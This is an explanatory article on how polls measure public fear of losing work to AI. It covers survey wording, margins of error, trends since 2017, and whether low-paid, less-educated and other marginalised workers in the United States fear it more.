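# Public fear of losing work to AI and how it shapes attitudes in marginalised communities

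## What counts as fear of AI job loss, and who counts as marginalised?

Fear of AI job loss is the belief or worry that artificial intelligence will do work that people now do for pay. Worry about machines replacing workers is older than AI. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) traces it from the textile mills of northern England to a US Secretary of Labor who asked in 1927 whether mechanisation merely dispensed with workers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, pollsters, economists and psychologists have tried to measure the fear of losing work to AI. Some have looked at people who have less to fall back on, such as workers on low pay, ethnic minorities, disabled people and residents of poor districts. The published figures range from a few percent of workers to nearly three-quarters of adults, largely because researchers asked about different things.

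### Four questions about one worker

Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) describes Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in Little Ferry, New Jersey. She lost a job writing letters to government officials in favour of particular policies, and suspects that AI had a role. A pollster could have reached her a year earlier, while she still had the work.

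Polls about AI job loss can ask people about their own job, their household or the whole country. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), conducted for a progressive economic policy group, 6% of employed Americans chose the answer "AI will replace my job". A question about the household also covers respondents who might be worried only about someone they live with. In the Reuters poll, taken the same month, 53% of adults worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. Asking about the country, McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a Pew Research Center report, that 71% of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years.

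Fear of losing work to AI can also mean fear of being replaced by a person who uses it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that "most people will lose their job to somebody who uses AI". He had made the same point a year earlier at a Milken Institute conference (2025). Learning to use a chatbot might help Schalhoub keep a client who would otherwise go to a rival writer with one, but it would not help if the client asked the chatbot for the letters directly. Pollsters rarely ask about this distinction. Verasight came closest in its December 2025 poll, *Americans are split on whether working alongside AI will protect jobs*, when it asked whether the threat of replacement falls as employees become more skilled with AI. About a third agreed, a third disagreed and a third did neither.

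Here, personal fear means the belief or worry that people will lose their own job to AI, or that someone in their household will. Societal fear means the belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country as a whole. Political scientists also use the term sociotropic concern for concern about what happens to others or to society rather than to oneself. This differs from societal fear because someone can expect fewer jobs nationally but worry only about their own.

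### Losing a job, losing tasks, losing pay

AI job displacement is the loss of a job, or of most of its tasks, because AI does the work instead. It is hard to identify mainly because the cause is hard to establish. Dixon (2026), in *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, asked 1,250 US workers whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023, and about 3% said they had. He cautions that workers can hardly know for sure whether AI was the cause. Everyone in his sample also had a job at the time, so the survey missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for work.

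People who never got a job are another difficult case. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide displacement in US payroll records, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other work. That gap can include young people who were never hired. The definition above does not cover them because they lost an opening rather than a job, though their fear of AI may be as well founded as anyone's.

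Most of AI's effects on work so far have been milder than displacement. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that employers in Denmark reorganised tasks while earnings and recorded hours hardly changed. But a change of tasks for one worker can mean the loss of a job for another. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of employed adults had AI handle at least one task they once passed to a coworker or contractor. This is a small change to the delegating worker's day, but the task may be most of the job for the contractor who used to get it, and freelancers like Schalhoub are in the contractor's position.

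AI can also make a job worse without ending it. In the Ipsos survey, 24% of employed respondents expected AI to make their job harder or less satisfying but not replace it, four times as many as expected to be replaced. Lower pay is a different concern from either of these. Gallup (2023) asked workers separately whether they worried about lower wages, reduced benefits, layoffs, shorter hours and technology making their job obsolete.

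General job insecurity, the sense that one's job is unstable or at risk for any reason, underlies all of these. Psychologists have studied it for decades without reference to AI. A cleaner on a temporary contract may say yes to a survey question about fear of AI when their unease comes from the contract. Where disadvantaged workers hold less secure jobs, some of their measured fear of AI may therefore be general job insecurity, and researchers cannot separate the two if the survey covers only AI.

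### An estimate and a feeling

Psychologists distinguish between cognitive job insecurity, which is how likely people think they are to lose their job, and affective job insecurity, which is how worried they are about it. Görgens-Ekermans, Ghezzi and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of cognitive and affective job insecurity*, conclude that researchers need to measure both. People who think they are likely to lose their job aren't always the most worried. A writer with savings who is close to retirement might put her chance of losing work at 60% and worry little, while a single parent with no savings might put it at 5% and lose sleep over it. Losing a job does more harm to people with little money, so poor people may worry more than others even when they estimate the same risk.

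The most exact way to record workers' estimates of their own risk is to ask for a subjective job-loss probability, the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they will lose their job within a stated time. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI (the kind that produces text, images, audio or video on request) in the next two years. The average answer was 20%. Among workers who did not use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, and a minority with high answers pulled the average up. The average is therefore not the share of workers who expected to lose their job, and it can't be compared directly with the share of people who tell a poll they are worried.

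Comparing groups is also difficult because they may understand the same question differently. Görgens-Ekermans and her co-authors tested two job-insecurity scales on workers in China, Italy, South Africa and the United States before concluding that cross-country comparisons were sound. Such a test needs several questions on the same subject, but most polls on AI and jobs include only one.

### Who is marginalised

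A marginalised community is a group that wider society underserves or excludes, for instance because of poverty, race, disability or gender identity. There is no agreed list. *PEAs in Pods*, a public-engagement project at universities in Manchester, includes people in deprived areas, older people, people who have been homeless and ethnically diverse communities. Which age group counts as disadvantaged depends on the kind of disadvantage. The project includes older people because they seldom take part in discussions of what technology does, whereas in the US payroll records young people fell behind.

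Whether workers count as marginalised also depends on whether they are compared with people in other countries or in their own. Jacobs surveyed workers in India online, and 77% of those who answered were university graduates. They work in a poorer country than Britons or Americans do, but they are among the better placed within India. Jacobs warns against treating them as typical. This is partly because of digital exclusion, the lack of the devices, money or skills needed to use the internet, which keeps many of the poorest people out of online surveys. In the United States, Ipsos lends a tablet and an internet connection to members of its standing pool of respondents who lack them, but this is expensive and few researchers do it in poorer countries.

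A person can also be disadvantaged in several ways at once, and the disadvantages may compound. A poll would count a low-paid, disabled Black woman separately in its tables by income, race, sex and, if it has one, disability. It would have no row for people who share all four characteristics, because a national sample seldom contains enough of them.

Researchers have studied fear of AI job loss among low-paid and less-educated workers, racial minorities, women, disabled people, transgender and nonbinary people, residents of deprived areas, and workers in poorer countries, but they have studied some of these groups much more than others. Groundwork Collaborative could split the Ipsos results by pay and race because Ipsos routinely records both. Ipsos also adjusts its sample to match the population on gender, but only as male or female, and it makes no adjustment for disability. For disabled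 workers, *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) relies on a single American report from 2024. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) looks at Latin America.

### Using AI, working in its path, hearing about it

"Exposure" has at least three meanings in this literature, and writers do not always specify which they intend.

Hands-on exposure means using an AI tool, rather than hearing or reading about it. The share of people who count as users depends on how often they must use it. In the Ipsos survey, 17% of employed Americans used AI at work every day, while 62% had used it at least rarely. Whether their employer required it may also matter. Among people who used AI at work at least a few times a month, 14% did so only or mostly because they had to.

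Occupational exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not workers actually use AI. Researchers estimate it from task descriptions, so a secretary who has never used a chatbot can have high exposure. Hartley and colleagues found that office and administrative workers used AI less than their exposure would predict, while managers used it more.

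Exposure can also mean exposure to information, such as news of layoffs, a colleague's story or a speech by a chief executive. The secretary may have plenty of this and no practice with the tools. Hartley and his co-authors asked separately whether people had heard of generative AI, had ever used it and used it for their job. A survey needs roughly these three questions, at a minimum, to distinguish information from experience.

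### What each kind of study can show

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether using AI makes people more afraid for their jobs.

In a cross-sectional poll, researchers question many people once. With a good sample, they can learn how common the fear is and whether AI users report more of it than non-users, but not which came first. Using AI may frighten people, or frightened people may take up AI to protect themselves. Jacobs found that people who expected AI to automate their job would accept less money to give it up, and he notes that a pessimistic temperament could produce both answers. Repeating the poll helps only a little, because it tracks national opinion without identifying which individuals changed their minds. In Pew's polls, for example, the share of people expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

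In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly and compare each person's answers over time, so a gloomy disposition that stays constant can't explain a change in their answers. Gallup has done this with US employees over four rounds between 2023 and early 2026. Other things can still change at the same time, as when an employer introduces AI and announces layoffs in the same month. The Pew Research Center (2025) also draws its respondents from what it calls a panel, a standing group recruited by random sampling of home addresses, but a single poll of that group is still cross-sectional.

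In an interview study, a researcher talks at length with a small group, often a few dozen people. Interviews bring out reasons that pollsters didn't think to offer as answers, and they can reach people who ignore surveys. But they cannot establish how common a view is. If 12 of 20 people interviewed in a community centre fear for their jobs, it doesn't follow that about 60% of the neighbourhood does.

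A pre-post study measures the same people before and after an event, without a comparison group. If fear drops after a workshop on AI, the workshop may be the reason, but the drop could also be due to a quiet month in the news, participants wanting to please the organisers, or the most sceptical participants not answering the second questionnaire.

A randomised experiment deals with most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment, such as a month with an AI tool, or to a comparison group. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so researchers can attribute later differences to the treatment. The results apply to the treatment and participants studied, so a month with a tool supplied by a university may not show how people respond to a year with one imposed by an employer. An experiment would also need enough disadvantaged participants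 to test whether use affects them differently from everyone else. Few studies of any design examine both how disadvantage affects hands-on use and how that use affects fear.

### The margin of error

A poll of some people gives only an approximate figure for all of them. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

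where *p* is the share who gave the answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of people who answered. If a pollster drew many samples in the same way, the range from the margin below the result to the margin above it would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100.

Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people. For an answer that half of them gave, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,533) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. Ipsos publishes 2.7 because it weights the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population. Weighting makes the result a little less certain, so Ipsos multiplies the margin by the square root of a "design effect" of 1.16.

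If 150 of those people belong to one minority group, the unweighted margin of error on an answer that half of them gave is 8 points. This subgroup margin of error, the sampling uncertainty of a figure for one group in a poll, is always larger than the margin for the whole sample. A comparison between two groups is even less certain, because both figures can be off. If the other group has 900 members, the margin on the difference is nearly 9 points (the square root of 8.0² + 3.3²), so a gap of 6 points could be chance.

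The formula measures only the chance error in random selection, and Dixon's survey used volunteers from an online pool instead of a random sample. It also doesn't account for who refuses to answer or how people understand the question. These other sources of error can affect results for minorities more. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites "nationally representative" British health surveys in which one agency put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another at 6%. The agencies' figures for the white European majority showed no such discrepancy.

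## How many people fear losing work to AI, and why do polls differ?

Between November 2025 and August 2026, US pollsters found that 18% to 71% of people feared AI would eliminate jobs, depending on the poll. Sampling error explains little of that range. In June, Reuters found that 53% of respondents worried about a job loss in their household, with a margin of error of 2 points. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that in August, Gallup found 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, with a margin of error of 6 points. Even if the true values lie at the closest ends of those margins, they are 18 points apart.

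Gallup runs two surveys. The August figure comes from its annual telephone poll, which reached 507 people with jobs (Gallup, 2026). Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) uses the other, a far larger quarterly survey of employees. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed nearly the same group of adults at two points in the year (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026) covers a poll from the turn of the year. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, had YouGov survey almost 52,000 Americans. Pew Research Center (2026) has published the wording of the question behind its finding that 71% expect fewer jobs.

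| Source | Dates | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp (Gallup) | 4–19 February 2026 | 23,717 employees | How likely they are to lose their job within five years to new technology, automation, robots or AI | 18% very or somewhat likely |
| Verasight | 22 December 2025 – 5 January 2026 | 1,000 adults | How far they are "concerned about AI taking your job in 2026" | 23% very or somewhat concerned |
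| Saad (Gallup) | 3–24 August 2026 | 507 workers | Whether they worry that their job will soon "become obsolete because of technology" | 27% worried |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February – 20 March 2026 | 1,330 adults | How worried they are that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours | 29% very or somewhat worried |
| Reuters | June 2026 | 4,531 adults | Whether they worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work (Reuters' paraphrase) | 53% worried |
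| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June – 19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | What impact AI will have on "employment and jobs" over ten years | 58% negative |
| Anthropic | 1 November – 11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Which of 20 possible harms from AI concern them, and how much | 64% worried about job loss |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | Whether AI will lead to more or fewer US jobs over 20 years | 71% fewer |

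### Whose job is at stake

The four lowest figures come from questions about the respondent's own job. The household question falls in the middle, and questions about jobs in general produce the highest figures. Anthropic asked people which harms they felt personally concerned by, so its figure may include people worried about strangers losing their jobs as well as people worried about their own.

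Ipsos, which polls for Reuters, has asked about both personal and societal fear. In August 2025, 71% of the 4,446 adults it polled feared AI could "put people out of work permanently", according to *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* (Ticong, 2025). Ten months later, it asked a sample of similar size about their own households and got the 53%. Other polls show fear rising over those months, so the lower figure is probably due more to the question than to the date.

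Asking about a household also covers more jobs. If 27% of workers fear for their own job, as in Gallup's August poll, and partners' fears are independent, then at least one partner is afraid in 47% of couples who both work (1 − 0.73²). Partners probably share some worries, which would lower the figure, and many households have only one worker or none. Still, a household question can produce a much higher figure than a question about one job without anyone being more afraid.

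Annenberg's two questions allow the closest comparison of personal and societal fear, because 1,241 people took part in both rounds. In the first round, 29% worried about their own job or hours. Four months later, in the second, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment. Much of that gap arises because the 29% is a share of all adults, including the 30% who said they were not working. Among those who were working, about 41% were worried.

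The gap between personal and general fears also varies with age. Among adults aged 30 to 49, only 8% of whom were out of work, 44% feared for their own job and 57% expected harm to jobs in general. Among adults under 30, the figures were 29% and 69%. Only about 220 respondents were under 30, so their estimates are rough, but a 40-point difference is too large to be chance. Many young people seem to expect trouble in the job market without expecting to lose their current job.

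The two beliefs are also compatible. If the number of jobs fell by 5%, the 71% in Pew's poll would be right, and most workers would still keep their jobs. Pew did not give respondents a way to say how many jobs they expected to be lost.

### Worry, likelihood and where pollsters draw the line

In Gallup's August survey, 27% of respondents worried about losing their jobs in "the near future". In its February survey, 18% thought they were likely to lose their jobs within the next five years. This seems backwards at first, because more people should fear for their jobs over the longer period.

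The results differ partly because people can worry about things they think unlikely. A worker who gives her job a one-in-ten chance of disappearing can call that unlikely and still worry about it. The answer scales also differ. In August people could only say "worried" or "not worried", while in February they chose among degrees of likelihood. Fear may also have risen in the six months between the surveys. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

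Verasight's result also suggests that asking whether people are "worried" or think a loss "likely" matters more than the period the question covers. Verasight asked only about 2026, and 23% of adults were concerned. Since 28% did not work, that is about 32% of those who did, nearly twice the share of Gallup's employees who thought a loss likely within five years. Straight Arrow News' *Half of Americans are using AI at work* mentions a Fox News poll in which 69% of employed voters were unconcerned about their job being cut in the next five years. At most 31% were concerned, which is also well above Gallup's figure.

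Both Gallup questions cover more than AI. The August question does not mention AI, so a cashier who fears losing work to self-checkout machines counts as worried. Both figures therefore overstate fear of AI by an unknown amount. Annenberg's question named AI but also covered reduced hours, which probably helps explain why its figure for employed people is higher than Verasight's.

Accurate reports of the same survey can also give different figures, depending on which answers they count as fear. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that roughly 19% of employees in early 2026 thought it somewhat or very likely that their job would be eliminated. In most rounds of the same Gallup surveys, only 3% to 4% called it very likely.

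Anthropic used the lowest threshold for counting someone as worried. Its respondents first marked the harms that concerned them, then rated each on a five-point scale, and Anthropic counted the top four points as worried. Annenberg counted only the top two points on a four-point scale. If it had also included people who were "not too worried", its figure would have risen from 29% to 50% of all adults, or about 71% of those in work. This comparison is rough because the two scales have different labels, but it shows that much of Anthropic's 64% could come from mild unease.

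Counting everyone above the lowest point of the scale as worried also makes groups look more alike, because it hides differences in how strongly people feel. Anthropic found that job loss was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and it notes that where Americans disagreed about AI, they differed mostly in how strongly they felt. On Annenberg's personal question, Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to be worried, and the party gap in the Reuters poll was the same size.

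Averages can also mislead. Hartley and colleagues found that people put their chance of losing their job at 20% on average. This looks much like Gallup's 18% or 19%, but very different sets of answers can produce that average. If eight out of ten workers put their risk at 5% and the other two put it at 80%, the average is 20%, and two of them have good reason to be afraid. The average is also 20% if all ten answer 20%, though perhaps none of them expects to lose their job.

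Some of the differences between polls come only from how news outlets report them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that half of the employees in Gallup's 2025 survey said it was "not at all likely" that technology would eliminate their job within five years. The Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 reported that about half had said bots might take their job in that time, down from 60% in 2023, which made it look as if fear had fallen. The 60% was probably also the share who answered "not at all likely", in which case fewer workers felt safe in 2025 than in 2023.

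### What has changed since 2017

Gallup's annual telephone poll has the longest record of workers' fear of technology. In 2017, 13% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete. According to Gallup (2023), the share was 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019 and 15% again in 2021, before rising to 22% in 2023. The Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani reported 20% for 2025 and 27% for 2026, the highest so far (*Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi*, 2026). The 2017 question was slightly broader, with "obsolete or unnecessary" where later ones had only "obsolete". If that change had any effect, it probably made the rise look smaller than it was.

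The doubling since 2017 is far too large to be chance, but the seven-point rise in the last year is less certain. If Gallup surveyed about as many workers in 2025 as in 2026, the margin of error on the change is also about seven points. Other surveys make last year's rise more believable. Sanders (2026) reports that the share of employees who thought they would probably lose their job within five years rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in February 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain that increase, since the later survey had 23,717 respondents. Pew's measure of societal fear rose seven points over two years.

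The first big increase in concern came between 2021 and 2023, and its timing suggests that ChatGPT caused it. Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, but had risen to 52% by August 2023. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) found that the rise in workers' fear came almost entirely from graduates, the people most likely to do the language-based work that ChatGPT could now handle.

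That increase reflected a growing fear of technology in particular, not general job insecurity. Gallup asks workers about five other threats, such as layoffs and wage cuts, and none of those worries rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. Worry about layoffs, at 20%, was far below the 31% that Gallup recorded in 2009 after the financial crisis.

General concern about AI has hardly changed since then, at 52% in Pew's polls in both 2023 and 2026, though expectations of job losses kept rising. But McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. Over the same two years, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%.

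Other surveys show younger people becoming warier. In Gallup's August poll, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 feared that technology would make their job obsolete, compared with about a fifth of older workers. The share among the younger group had risen eight percentage points in a year. In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, Americans became more negative about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive, and young adults' views worsened most.

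The causes of this second rise are less clear. Few people seem to have lost a job to AI. *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026) reports that only 1% of laid-off workers in Gallup's data named AI or automation as the main reason. Restructuring was a common answer, and a worker may not know whether AI caused it. Even so, job losses to AI on this scale could explain very little of the national trend.

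More employees now work for organisations that have adopted AI. Kemp found that 23% of these employees thought they would probably lose their job to technology within five years, against 18% of all employees. They were also more likely to say their organisation was reducing its workforce (23%, compared with 16% where the employer had not adopted AI). Hiring was more common too, except at organisations with 10,000 or more employees. At large organisations that had adopted AI, 33% of employees reported cuts and 30% reported expansion. Kemp suggests that these large employers may shape what the public thinks AI does to jobs.

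But adoption can explain only part of the rise. Since 41% of employees worked where the employer had adopted AI, Kemp's figures imply that about 14% or 15% of other employees expected to lose their job, 8 to 9 points lower than where AI had been adopted. Adoption had grown by three points in the previous quarter. A full year at that pace would add only about one point to the national figure, which rose by three. Most of the increase must have come from more people within one or both groups expecting to lose their job.

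News about layoffs may have increased fear. The Reuters poll followed a run of AI-related job cuts at large companies, including the software firm Intuit, which told staff in May that it would lay off 17% of its workforce. Improvements in AI may also have increased fear. Makridis found that workers in occupations highly exposed to AI were more afraid than others, and that the gap began to widen in early 2026. Repeated polls can't separate the two effects because AI improves at the same time as news about it increases.

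These trends are all from the United States. Tahaei and colleagues describe a 2021 survey of 10,000 people in eight countries, whose main fears about AI were job loss, social isolation and threats to humanity. People in non-Western societies saw some of the risks differently. But the survey was done before ChatGPT, when fear in the United States was much lower, so it is weak evidence of how common the fear is in those countries now.

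### Who the polls miss

Anthropic's survey has the smallest margin of error of these polls, at 0.6 points, but it covers only people who use the internet. Anthropic weighted the answers to match the whole resident population aged 16 and over, so people who are online represented people of the same age, education and ethnicity who are not. If the two groups feel differently, the result is wrong however many people answer. They may well feel differently, since people who are offline have had little chance to use AI.

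Pollsters have two main ways of reaching people without home internet. Until June 2024, Pew ran its surveys entirely online and gave these panel members tablets and data plans, as Ipsos still does. Pew now interviews some people by telephone instead. The difference could matter for a study of AI, because a tablet also gives someone a way to try a chatbot, while a telephone interview doesn't change their access.

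Gallup conducts its annual poll entirely by telephone, dialling random numbers, at least 80% of them mobile, and interviewing in Spanish where necessary. This brings in people who would never join an online panel. But the samples are small, and only some of the people in them are employed. The 2023 poll included 491 workers, of whom 150 were non-white, a category that combines Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. Only 78 workers had no education beyond high school, so the margin of error for that group is at least 11 points. Gallup gave their answers about double weight to make up for the shortage.

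The problem is worse for smaller groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, Gallup's 2026 poll would include about five workers from it. Pew's sample would include about 35 members, which gives a margin of error of around 17 points. Anthropic's would include about 520, which gives a margin of 4 or 5 points, if members of the group were as likely as anyone else to join an online panel.

To get enough responses from a small group, pollsters usually oversample it. They interview more of its members than its share of the population would produce, then give each of them less weight in the national total. Anthropic oversampled small states, aiming for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, though it reached only 232 in Alaska. Within each state it also set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but not for disability or income.

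A pollster can also survey one group alone. The polling firm HarrisX and Merit America questioned 3,048 lower-wage workers for the poll behind Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), and 68% of them earned less than $35,000 a year. That is many times more lower-wage workers than a national poll would include. The published margin of error is still 3.1 points, which is what a simple random sample of about 1,000 would give, perhaps because HarrisX had to weight the answers heavily. It also ran the survey online, so the poorest workers without internet access could not take part.

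Most measures of personal fear leave out people without a job. Gallup asks its question only of people in work, and Verasight and Annenberg record everyone else as not working, whether they are retired, unable to find a first job or already out of work because of AI. As displacement spreads, the figures therefore leave out some of the people it harms most. The Reuters poll's household question at least lets them answer.

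Weighting can't make up for people who see a survey and decide not to answer. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and found that 14 claimed a representative sample but used the term inconsistently. In 38, the researchers designed the study without feedback from participants. Tahaei and colleagues warn that discriminatory questions can intimidate members of marginalised groups and keep them from taking part, and that some communities distrust surveys because researchers have exploited them before.

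## Do low-paid and less-educated workers fear it more?

In the United States, low-paid workers seem somewhat more likely than well-paid ones to expect AI to take their job. Fear is less clearly linked to education. Workers without a degree used to worry about technology far more than graduates did, but graduates now worry about as much, and polls differ on which group is more afraid.

### How graduates caught up

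In 2021, only 8% of employed graduates told Gallup they worried that technology would make their job obsolete, about a third of the share among workers without a degree. Marketplace (2023), which spoke to Gallup's Lydia Saad, reported that workers without degrees had been the most anxious for as long as Gallup had asked. By August 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, worry had jumped to 20% among graduates but was still about 24% among other workers. Astro Awani reports figures of 29% for graduates and 25% for everyone else in August 2026. Graduates therefore account for almost all of the increase since 2021.

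Graduates may not have become more worried than other workers, though. If half of Gallup's 507 respondents had degrees, chance could produce a gap of about 8 points. Astro Awani also gives 2017 figures of 15% and 10%, apparently with graduates first. That contradicts Saad's account, so the broadcaster probably reversed the figures.

Between 2021 and 2023, worry rose more among workers earning less than $100,000 than among those earning more, even though nearly all of the rise came from graduates. Graduates earning less than $100,000 may have driven the increase, but Gallup did not publish figures for them. A poll that splits its results by only education or only pay could miss a difference in the other.

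### The Groundwork survey

The clearest evidence of a difference by pay comes from the Ipsos survey for Groundwork Collaborative. From 11 to 16 June 2026, Ipsos questioned 1,533 adults aged 18 to 75 online, in English or Spanish. Of these, 1,309 had a job and 224 wanted one. Ipsos weighted the results so that the jobseekers' share matched a broad official measure of unemployment.

In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 10% of workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners. Respondents chose one answer, and the other options were that AI would improve their job by helping with some tasks, make some tasks harder, make the job less satisfying, or have no effect. Ipsos has not published the number of people in each income group, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the 5-point gap. With 300 people in each group, the margin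 of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points, slightly smaller than the gap. With 200 in each, it would be about 5.5 points, slightly larger than the gap.

Low-paid and less-educated workers differed much more from others in whether they expected to gain from AI. Among graduates, 46% thought AI would improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Semafor reports a similar gap by pay: 40% of those making $100,000 or more expected an improvement, compared with 19% of those making under $50,000. Both gaps are too large to be explained by chance.

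The published figures also imply that low-paid workers were more likely than others to expect AI to have no effect on their jobs, even though they were also more likely to expect it to replace them. Groundwork reports that "more than one in five" workers earning under $50,000 thought AI would make their job harder or less fulfilling. Subtracting these workers and those who expected replacement or improvement leaves roughly half who expected no effect or skipped the question, compared with 36% of all employed respondents.

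The classes hardly differed in their views of AI's effect on work in general. Ipsos asked everyone to choose between two statements about AI in US workplaces, and two-thirds chose the one saying that AI makes the worker experience worse "by eliminating jobs and putting greater pressure on workers". Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) describes this view as consistent across race, gender, education and income. The statement combines two complaints, so some people may have chosen it because of the pressure and not the job losses. Still, the same people answered both questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the contrast in their answers.

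Groundwork Collaborative's mission is to advance a "progressive economic worldview and narrative", according to its profile on a nonprofit jobs site (Idealist, *Groundwork Collaborative*). Ipsos drew the sample and published the wording of the AI questions with their overall results, so Groundwork's politics are more likely to have affected what it emphasised than the numbers. Its brief, subtitled "Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else", presents the share of low-paid workers who expected AI to make their job worse as a sign of inequality. But the share among all employed respondents was 24%, so low-paid workers were no more likely than average to expect this. The gap in how many workers expected AI to improve their job does support Groundwork's account of a class divide.

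Ipsos asked only people with a job the replacement question, but it asked everyone about AI's effect on their line of work. Among the unemployed, 41% thought the effect was already negative, compared with 27% of people in work, and 17% called it very negative, compared with 8%. Some unemployed people may have lost work to AI, while others may have been looking for an explanation for a long job search. The survey data don't show how common each explanation is.

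The August release is the first from a yearlong study, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Ipsos has not yet published answers on whether people expect to be laid off within three months and whether they worry that jobs they are qualified for will disappear within ten years. A breakdown of those answers by pay could show how much of low-paid workers' fear of AI is general job insecurity.

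### Polls that find something else

The Reuters poll, also taken in June 2026, found no such divide by education. The 53% who worried about someone in their household losing work were "spread fairly evenly" across education levels, ages and genders. Reuters did not give the figures for each group, but with 4,531 respondents, a gap of more than about four points would probably not be due to chance.

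The Center Square's *70% of Americans 'concerned' AI will take jobs* (2026) reports more fear among the less educated. Noble Predictive Insights surveyed 2,585 registered voters for the news service in early June. About 40% of those with a high school education or less were "very concerned" about AI replacing their jobs, compared with 36% of all voters. The article also gives a figure of 41% for people in households with incomes below $50,000, which probably refers to "very concerned" too. The gap between graduates and others must be larger than the gap between the least educated and all voters. If four in ten of these voters had degrees, about 32% of graduates would have been very concerned.

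Anthropic found the opposite in its much larger survey. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than those with a high school education or less. Worry was lowest in Mississippi, one of the poorest states, at 57%. This fits the pattern by education, though state averages are weak evidence about poor people.

Pew Research Center's *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (February 2025) found that 57% of graduates were worried about how employers might use AI, compared with 48% of other workers. But lower-income workers in the same survey were more likely than upper-income ones to think AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them personally (37% against 26%).

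| Survey | What people considered | Less educated or lower paid | More educated or better paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2026 | Technology making their own job obsolete | 25% (no degree) | 29% (degree) |
| Ipsos, 2026 | AI replacing their own job | 10% (under $50,000) | 5% (high earners) |
| Pew Research Center, published 2025 | AI reducing their own opportunities | 37% (lower income) | 26% (upper income) |
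| Pew Research Center, published 2025 | AI in the workplace generally | 48% (no degree) | 57% (degree) |
| Reuters, 2026 | Job loss in their household | Similar at all education levels | Similar at all education levels |
| The Center Square, 2026 | AI replacing their jobs, probably including other people's | 40% very concerned (high school or less) | About 32% (graduates, estimated) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Job loss as one of 20 harms from AI | Nearly 10 points lower (high school or less) | Nearly 10 points higher (postgraduates) |

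### Why the polls disagree

Much of the disagreement could come from whose job the question is about. Disadvantaged workers might be more afraid for their own jobs, while educated people might worry more about AI in general because they hear more about it. The Ipsos and Pew surveys both support this, since in each survey the same respondents gave a different pattern of answers when the question changed.

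In the Pew survey, only 76% of workers without a degree had heard of AI being used in workplaces, compared with 91% of graduates. Among all workers, including those who had not heard of it, 33% of those without a degree expected fewer opportunities for themselves, slightly below the 35% of those whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. As a share of those who had heard of workplace AI, the figures are about 43% for workers without a degree, 38% for those with a bachelor's degree and 26% for postgraduates, assuming the last two groups were equally likely to have heard of it. Low awareness may therefore hide some of the pessimism that less-educated workers would report if they knew more about the technology.

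Greater worry about AI does not always mean less hope. Graduates in the Pew survey were more likely than other workers to feel worried about AI in the workplace, but also more likely to feel hopeful and excited. Upper-income workers were more likely to be hopeful than lower-income workers (45% against 30%), but about as likely to be worried. Looking only at worry would miss this difference between income groups.

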